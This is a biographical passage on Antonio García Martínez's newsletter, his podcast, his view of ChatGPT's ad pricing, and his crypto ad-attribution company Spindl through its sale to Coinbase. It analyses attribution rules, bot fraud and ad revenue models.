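He announced the newsletter's return in *Merging to master*, an undated Pull Request post that sets out his travel plans from July 2021 onward. The founders of Substack, the company that hosts the newsletter, had offered him an advance to write full-time. He compared the advance to a startup's first investment, a debt he would have to scramble to repay. He promised one free and one paid post a week on three main subjects: privacy; "the Zuckerberg Parenthesis", the theme of a second book he meant to publish in instalments; and what he saw as Americans'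 loss of any group to belong to apart from their employer. He has also been involved with the University of Austin, a private university that critics of mainstream campuses founded in 2021.

He also wrote about privacy at a time when his own trade, online advertising, was changing. Apple had restricted the identifier that let advertisers follow a phone's user from one app to another, and Google was planning changes too. In The Pull Request's *Ben Thompson and Eric Seufert on the future of privacy*, a recorded conversation with two technology analysts, he described a shift towards storing personal data on the phone and targeting ads there. He thought the shift would affect much more than advertising, including health data and records of people's movements.

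By November 2021 he had become interested in crypto. García Martínez (2021), in *Advertising and Web3*, said he was disappearing down the "rabbit hole" of Web3, a proposed version of the web built on blockchains, and argued that advertising was worth preserving there. He developed this argument in July 2022 in Spindl's *Everything is an ad network*. Crypto companies had attracted users by giving away tokens whose price kept rising. Once prices fell, he argued, they would have to find customers as other companies do, and would need to know which ads worked.

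He imagined an advertiser putting its budget in a wallet and publishing its terms onchain, including the reward for each new user. Anyone who thought they could bring in users, from a celebrity to a social network, could then try to earn the reward. He hoped that open protocols would replace the middlemen who take much of the money in online advertising. Yet his own example still needs a middleman, since he concedes that when several advertisers want the same person, somebody has to rank their ads, and "suddenly we have an ad auction on our hands". A note at the end of the essay says that Spindl used it and a companion piece as its pitch to raise money.

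In *Joe and I*, García Martínez (2022) discussed the historian Daniel Boorstin's idea of the "pseudo-event", something people stage so that others will report it. García Martínez's example was his own appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, which brought him 20,000 Twitter followers but few newsletter subscribers. He suspected it was also the only reason a young crypto investor had agreed to meet him. He predicted that Rogan would outlast the Spotify employees who objected to the podcaster, and compared those employees to his own opponents at Apple.

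García Martínez did not keep to the newsletter's schedule of two posts a week. That pace would have produced about sixty posts between early January and early August 2022, but *The Pull Request* lists twelve, including several on the war in Ukraine and one on refugees at the country's border. As of October 2026, the latest post was *Would you die for the DAO?*, dated 5 August 2022, so he seems to have abandoned the newsletter once he had a company to run.

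### Moment of Zen

He continued to comment on the news as a regular host of *Moment of Zen*, a show from Turpentine, the investor Erik Torenberg's podcast company. The other regular hosts were Torenberg and Dan Romero, a co-founder of the social network Farcaster. The show was meant to be weekly and had reached its fortieth episode by early September 2023, so it probably began around the end of 2022.

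The hosts talked about technology, business, immigration, housing in San Francisco and foreign policy. According to notes from Turpentine, García Martínez spoke with the foreign policy scholar Walter Russell Mead in September 2023 about religion, Israel and the American political crisis. A month later he took part in an episode on the war in Gaza. On Apple Podcasts, one reviewer praised the guests, while another predicted that the show would help explain how the technology industry came to embrace "truly heinous reactionary views". The second reviewer was judging the hosts and guests as a group, not García Martínez in particular.

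He appeared in an episode about crypto and gaming in May 2024, but his name isn't in the notes for the next seven episodes, which ran up to early September. The show continued after that, but in June 2026 its newest listed episode was still a discussion of cities between Torenberg and the writer Samo Burja, which Turpentine had released on 9 August 2025. The show appears to have stopped, although there is no sign that it formally ended.

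### AI and the advertising in ChatGPT

García Martínez seems to have published little about AI risk or regulation. His newsletter stopped appearing nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the podcast's main AI episodes of 2024 featured other people. In one, Torenberg and the economist Noah Smith interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about topics including a California bill to regulate large AI models. Another covered an AI arms race between the United States and China. An October 2023 episode included a segment on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that favours developing technology as fast as possible, but García Martínez joined the recording only after that segment.

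In December 2025 he defended David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. García Martínez had a stake in crypto policy because it directly affected the business of Coinbase, which had bought his company that January. His support for Sacks also isn't evidence of which AI rules, if any, he would accept.

He knows far more about advertising, and he made a forecast about it that others can check. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American users of the free version and of an $8-a-month subscription (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). That month, García Martínez wrote that OpenAI's plan to sell the ads at fixed CPM prices would fail.

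There are good reasons to doubt such a plan. A fixed CPM puts the risk on the advertiser, who pays the same whether or not anybody clicks. It also sets one price for showings that differ greatly in value. A shoe shop would pay a lot to reach somebody asking ChatGPT which running shoes to buy, but almost nothing to reach somebody asking for help with a poem. An auction like FBX lets prices reflect that difference.

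OpenAI began accepting advertisers on 6 February. According to PPC Land (2026), it charged $60 per thousand impressions, while Facebook's owner, Meta, often charged less than $20. An advertiser would need about 11 clicks per thousand impressions to match the 2025 average of $5.26 per click on Google ads. OpenAI also required a commitment of at least $200,000, which suited early customers such as Ford and Target but shut out the small shops for which García Martínez had once built AdGrok. More than half of the small businesses in one survey spent under $1,000 a month on marketing, so the minimum exceeded what they would spend in sixteen years.

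OpenAI was already describing something different in a company podcast on 9 February. Asad Awan, who led its efforts to make money from ChatGPT, imagined a shop owner telling ChatGPT to sell more shoes in the Midwest. The system would run experiments and come back with "the right bid". This implies an auction for advertisers who care about results. OpenAI later introduced pay-per-click pricing and self-service buying, which lets an advertiser set up a campaign without a salesperson.

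García Martínez was therefore right that fixed CPM sales would not be enough on their own. It is less clear that they failed. Adding a second way to pay doesn't show that the first one lost money or drove advertisers away, and companies that mainly want to become better known may still prefer to pay per showing. OpenAI may also have planned the change from the start, since a new seller has no click history to help it predict what an ad is worth. Google's AdWords went through the same stages. It opened in 2000 with fixed prices per thousand showings and began auctioning clicks in 2002, after the first version had already attracted thousands of advertisers.

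## Spindl and Coinbase, 2022 to 2026

When García Martínez stopped writing his newsletter in August 2022, he was already building Spindl, a company that measured advertising for crypto applications. Its customers had trouble telling which ad or link had brought them each user, because blockchains don't record that information. A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read and that many computers keep in identical copies. People use it through a wallet, software that holds the keys to an address on the ledger and signs its transactions. When somebody swaps one token for another on a crypto exchange, the blockchain permanently records the wallet's address, the amounts and the time. It doesn't record the Twitter post that sent the person to the exchange, because that click took place on the ordinary web.

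Attribution means deciding which earlier ad, link or message gets the credit, and often the payment, for a customer's action. Specialist companies already sold this service to makers of websites and phone apps. In Blockworks' *Web3 marketers are ‘flying blind,’ says Spindl’s Garcia-Martinez*, a write-up of a podcast interview, García Martínez said he was surprised that crypto companies valued at billions of dollars didn't know where their users came from or what a user was worth. Spindl gave examples of such questions in its funding announcement, including how much revenue the lending service Aave made per user and whether the Optimism network's token giveaway had kept people using it.

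Axios reported in October 2022 that Spindl, then based in Miami, had raised $7 million. Ani Pai of the crypto fund Dragonfly and Jeff Morris Jr. of Chapter One led the seed round. Smaller investors included Dan Romero, who co-hosted *Moment of Zen* with García Martínez, and Eric Seufert, an analyst who had discussed privacy with him in The Pull Request. The Block's *Coinbase acquires web3 adtech platform Spindl* (2025) dates the company to 2022. One online biography gives 2023, but Spindl had already raised money by then. García Martínez named the company after the spindle of the Greek Fates, who spun each person's thread of life and cut it to length. He had preferred "Moira", but it did badly in a Twitter poll.

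### How Spindl assigned credit

According to Spindl's product guide, *Introduction*, a customer added a little code to its website. The code recorded page views and wallet connections, which linked a visitor's browser to a wallet address. Spindl also supplied trackable links, because a click in Discord's chat app otherwise looks like an unprompted visit. Spindl collected the onchain data itself by reading the blockchain.

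According to a December 2024 post on the Spindl blog by García Martínez and three colleagues, Spindl then grouped the browsers and phones that seemed to belong to one person with that person's wallets. It logged events as they came in but made no decision until a user did something the advertiser had agreed to pay for, since nobody can know in advance which visitors will trade. It then searched backwards through that user's record.

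Spindl first checked whether the user was already active. Each app set a churn window, the number of days within which a user must have done something meaningful in the app, beyond clicking a link to it, to count as active. An active user stayed credited to the source that had originally brought them, however they had arrived this time. If the user was new or had lapsed, Spindl gathered every contact within a shorter lookback window and credited either the earliest (first touch) or the latest (last touch). Most crypto apps used first touch.

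Suppose an exchange has a 45-day churn window and a 7-day lookback window, and somebody swaps tokens there today. The dates below are invented.

| Event | Days before the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last trade on the exchange | 60 | Outside the churn window, so the user has lapsed |
| Click on a Discord link | 12 | Outside the lookback window, so it doesn't count |
| Click on a Twitter link | 5 | Wins under first touch |
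| Click on a Google result | 1 | Wins under last touch |

If the exchange had promised $20 to whoever posted the link on Twitter, that person would earn it under first touch but get nothing under last touch. Spindl's engineers nevertheless called the choice between the rules "almost folkloric". The time windows matter as much as the choice of rule. With a 14-day lookback, first touch would credit Discord. If the user had last traded 30 days ago instead of 60, the old source would keep the credit, and none of the three clicks would count.

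Most crypto referral schemes used a simpler method, writing a code from the link into the transaction. This works for an app that advertises in one place, but an app that advertises on several sites may pay twice for the same user, because each site can show that it sent them. Spindl's *Flywheel v1.0 Litepaper, part 1*, a July 2024 description of its advertising system, gave an example from a promotion on Base, the blockchain network that Coinbase started on top of Ethereum. The promotion used quests, tasks that pay people to try out an app. About 63 percent of the people who did quests had done them on both Layer3 and Galxe, two rival sites.

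### Bots, lost connections and cause

Many of the users Spindl tracked were bots. Its longest-running "user", on the trading service Hashflow, had produced 105,954 events in 595 active days, or about 178 a day. When Spindl warned one client that it had more paid-for actions than page views, the client replied that "bots are people too". That view is reasonable for an exchange that earns a fee on every trade, but not for a game that needs human players.

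Spindl argued that publishers, the sites and apps that show ads, would have little reason to fake clicks if advertisers paid only for onchain actions. But publishers could still use bots to fake those actions. If an app pays $5 for each user's first deposit and each deposit costs 50 cents to make, a publisher with a thousand wallets can make $4,500 without bringing in any customers. Spindl's tools included a model for detecting when one person posed as many users, but its product guide gave no error rate for the model.

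Spindl also could not be certain which devices and wallets belonged to the same person. The engineers wrote that wallets were fairly stable but behaviour on the web was "very flakey", and that some services created a new wallet for each app. If somebody read a post on a phone and traded on a laptop, and nothing connected the two, the post got no credit for the trade. Some blockchain data arrived late, and Spindl could not revise its decision about an action after paying out on it.

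Spindl's method gives companies a consistent way to decide which source to pay, but even better records would not show whether an ad caused a trade. The same problem had inflated the returns claimed for FBX. The Google click in the table, for example, could have come from someone who had already decided to trade and was searching for the exchange's name. The only way to tell whether ads made a difference would be to withhold them from some people at random.

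The engineers hoped eventually to split the credit among several contacts, and pointed out that anyone could check the division on a public ledger. Outsiders could use the ledger to check the arithmetic, but not to confirm that a Discord post deserved 30 percent of the credit or to see the web clicks behind that figure, which Spindl kept in its own database.

### From measuring ads to selling them

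Spindl's customers kept asking what to try after web ads, a referral scheme and quests. Wallet apps and the people who ran Discord channels had audiences and wanted income. In May 2024, Spindl started a network to connect the two groups, and so began selling ads as well as measuring which ones worked. It announced the network in *Onchain advertising is here*.

FBX had recognised people by a browser cookie. The new network used wallet addresses, so advertisers could target people who had made certain trades. García Martínez told CoinDesk (2024) that this was "better for privacy" because it involved only transactions that were already public. That was a fair description of the ad network, but Spindl's *Flywheel v1.0 Litepaper, part 2* acknowledges that the company's measuring service connected browsing sessions with wallets. A wallet's public history also reveals how much money it holds, which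 most people would not choose to tell an advertiser.

The network let advertisers pay either a fixed amount per action or a share of the revenue from each user. It did not charge by CPM, the pricing García Martínez later criticised in ChatGPT's ads. Spindl called the revenue share "cost per value" and argued for it in *Cost per value (CPV)*.

The difference shows up when users vary a lot in value. Suppose a wallet app sends an exchange two new traders, and over the following year one pays $10 in fees and the other pays $500. At a fixed $30 per trader, the exchange pays the app $60, losing $20 on the first trader and making $470 on the second. With a 10 percent revenue share, it pays $1 for the first and $50 for the second, and can't pay more for either than that trader brought in. The app earns $51 instead of $60 and has to wait a year for the full amount.

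Spindl said the revenue share removed almost all the advertiser's risk. Most of that risk moves to the publisher, who has used up the ad space whether or not the new users trade. The arrangement discourages the fake deposits described above, because a publisher that trades with itself pays the whole fee and gets back only a tenth. It also suits García Martínez's view of crypto customers. In Blockworks' *Web2 models for Web3 ad attribution don’t work*, he said that companies rent crypto users instead of buying them, since many leave when the rewards stop. He compared the income from them to "a coupon payment on a bond", an image from his years on Goldman's credit desk.

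Flywheel was Spindl's plan to build the open marketplace that García Martínez had imagined in 2022. It would be a protocol, a set of shared rules that other companies could use without Spindl's permission. An advertiser would put its budget and terms in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions, and name an attribution provider it trusted. A publisher would supply a wallet address for payment and show the ad. After a user acted, the provider would determine which publisher had earned the credit and record the result onchain, and the contract would pay that publisher. Ordinary servers would still choose and display the ads, because blockchains are too slow and expensive.

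This design depends on the attribution provider. Spindl wrote that the provider should work for the advertiser and have no stake in a campaign's success. But *Web3 marketing startup Spindl launches on-chain ad network* (2024) reports that when the network opened, Spindl was its only provider and took a cut of the revenue. Spindl therefore earned more when it decided that an ad had worked. García Martínez acknowledged that the network needed rival providers and said he aimed to let them in within months.

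Flywheel ran late. In July 2024 Spindl expected to launch it by early September. In early September the ad system was running, but only partly onchain. In January 2025 Spindl moved the formal launch to a conference in Denver in late February, and in April it promised Flywheel for later that quarter.

### The sale to Coinbase

Coinbase announced on 31 January 2025 that it had bought Spindl. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it isn't known whether the investors made a profit on their $7 million. Spindl became a product team inside Base.

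Coinbase said that developers on Base struggled to find users. Its announcement, as Crowdfund Insider reproduced it, said that apps attract users, who attract more developers, and that advertising would speed this up. García Martínez wrote on the Spindl blog that months of conversation with Jesse Pollak, the Coinbase executive who created Base, had convinced him that Coinbase was the shortest path to his goal. A practical reason was that Coinbase owned a wallet app with millions of users. Spindl had observed six months earlier that a protocol is not a distribution channel, because somebody still has to own the screen where the ad appears.

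The sale fitted less well with García Martínez's hope of replacing the middlemen in online advertising, because Spindl's ad system now belonged to the largest crypto exchange in the United States. Coinbase promised to keep open standards, and Spindl said it would stay neutral and keep advertisers' and publishers' data separate. A rival exchange might still have hesitated to let a Coinbase team track where its customers came from.

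On 10 April 2025, Spindl began placing sponsored posts among the recommendations in Coinbase Wallet, the companies' first joint product. Advertisers could target wallets with balances above a certain amount or trades of a certain size, or upload their own list of addresses, much as Facebook's advertisers uploaded customer lists to Custom Audiences. Spindl's advertisers paid per action or by revenue share, usually in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.

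Coinbase renamed the wallet the Base app that summer and added a social network, chat and payments. On 30 July, García Martínez announced ads in the app in Spindl's *In crypto, everything is an ad*. Some appeared on the home page. Others promoted existing posts in the social feed, which drew its posts from Farcaster, Romero's social network. Advertisers could pay for clicks or new followers as well as trades.

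In the same post, García Martínez defended advertising to an industry that disliked it. He described wallet companies that refused ads but collected a commission on every swap button and charged apps $50,000 a year for a listing. He concluded that anything is an ad if somebody earns a fee when you act on it onchain. He was right that these companies already sold their users' attention, but his definition leaves out whether the user knows about the fee. He joked that nobody would recognise Spindl's posts as ads without the "SPONSORED" label that lawyers insisted on. That label is useful to people deciding where to put their savings. He also claimed that users often engaged with ads more than with ordinary posts, but gave no figures.

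### Coinbase drops the social strategy

The social feed lasted about half a year after the ads arrived. On 9 February 2026, the Base app team announced that it would concentrate on trading, close the feed and stop paying creators. Capozzalo and Omelchenko (2026) reported in *Base App Cuts Creator Rewards* that the app had paid about 17,000 creators a little over $450,000 in six months, or less than $30 each. Closing the feed also removed the space for the ads that boosted Farcaster posts.

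In July Pollak handed the app to Jordan Fish, a crypto entrepreneur known as Cobie. Pollak conceded that some of Base's social experiments had "disintegrated completely", according to The Block's *Coinbase's Jesse Pollak hands Base app leadership to Cobie* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase's big Base mistake offers an important lesson for the crypto industry*, thought few people had wanted to leave X and Instagram for a crypto alternative. He also thought Coinbase had built for a period when amateur investors kept arriving to buy new tokens, and that those investors had since moved on. If so, Spindl had a problem that better attribution could not fix, because many of its likely advertisers were startups looking for the same investors.

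On 10 September 2026, Coinbase changed the Base App's name back to Coinbase Wallet. The Block's *Coinbase rebrands Base App back to Coinbase Wallet* (2026) reported that Coinbase makes money from the app through trading and product fees but would not give details. Spindl's ads had run in the wallet before the social feed existed, so they could have continued after the feed ended. Coinbase has not said whether they did.

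Part of Flywheel survived but was put to a different use. Base's *Builder Codes*, a page of instructions for developers, includes an example in which a Flywheel contract handles the fee for a developer whose code is attached to a transfer. García Martínez's July 2025 post had counted such codes as advertising. They also resemble the simple referral tags that Spindl used to say were not real attribution, because nobody has to choose between competing sources.

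It is unclear whether Spindl has shut down. Its home page still led with the launch in the Base app when last archived, and the newest post in its blog's archive was the one from 30 July 2025. There appears to be no notice that the service has closed.

García Martínez's present job is also unconfirmed. The online biography that misdates Spindl calls him director of ads at Base, but the article it cites, The Block's report of the sale, does not state his title at Coinbase. Even if the biography was once correct, it may be out of date. In May, *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company was cutting one job in seven and reorganising its management. There is no public sign that García Martínez was among those who left or that he still runs advertising there.
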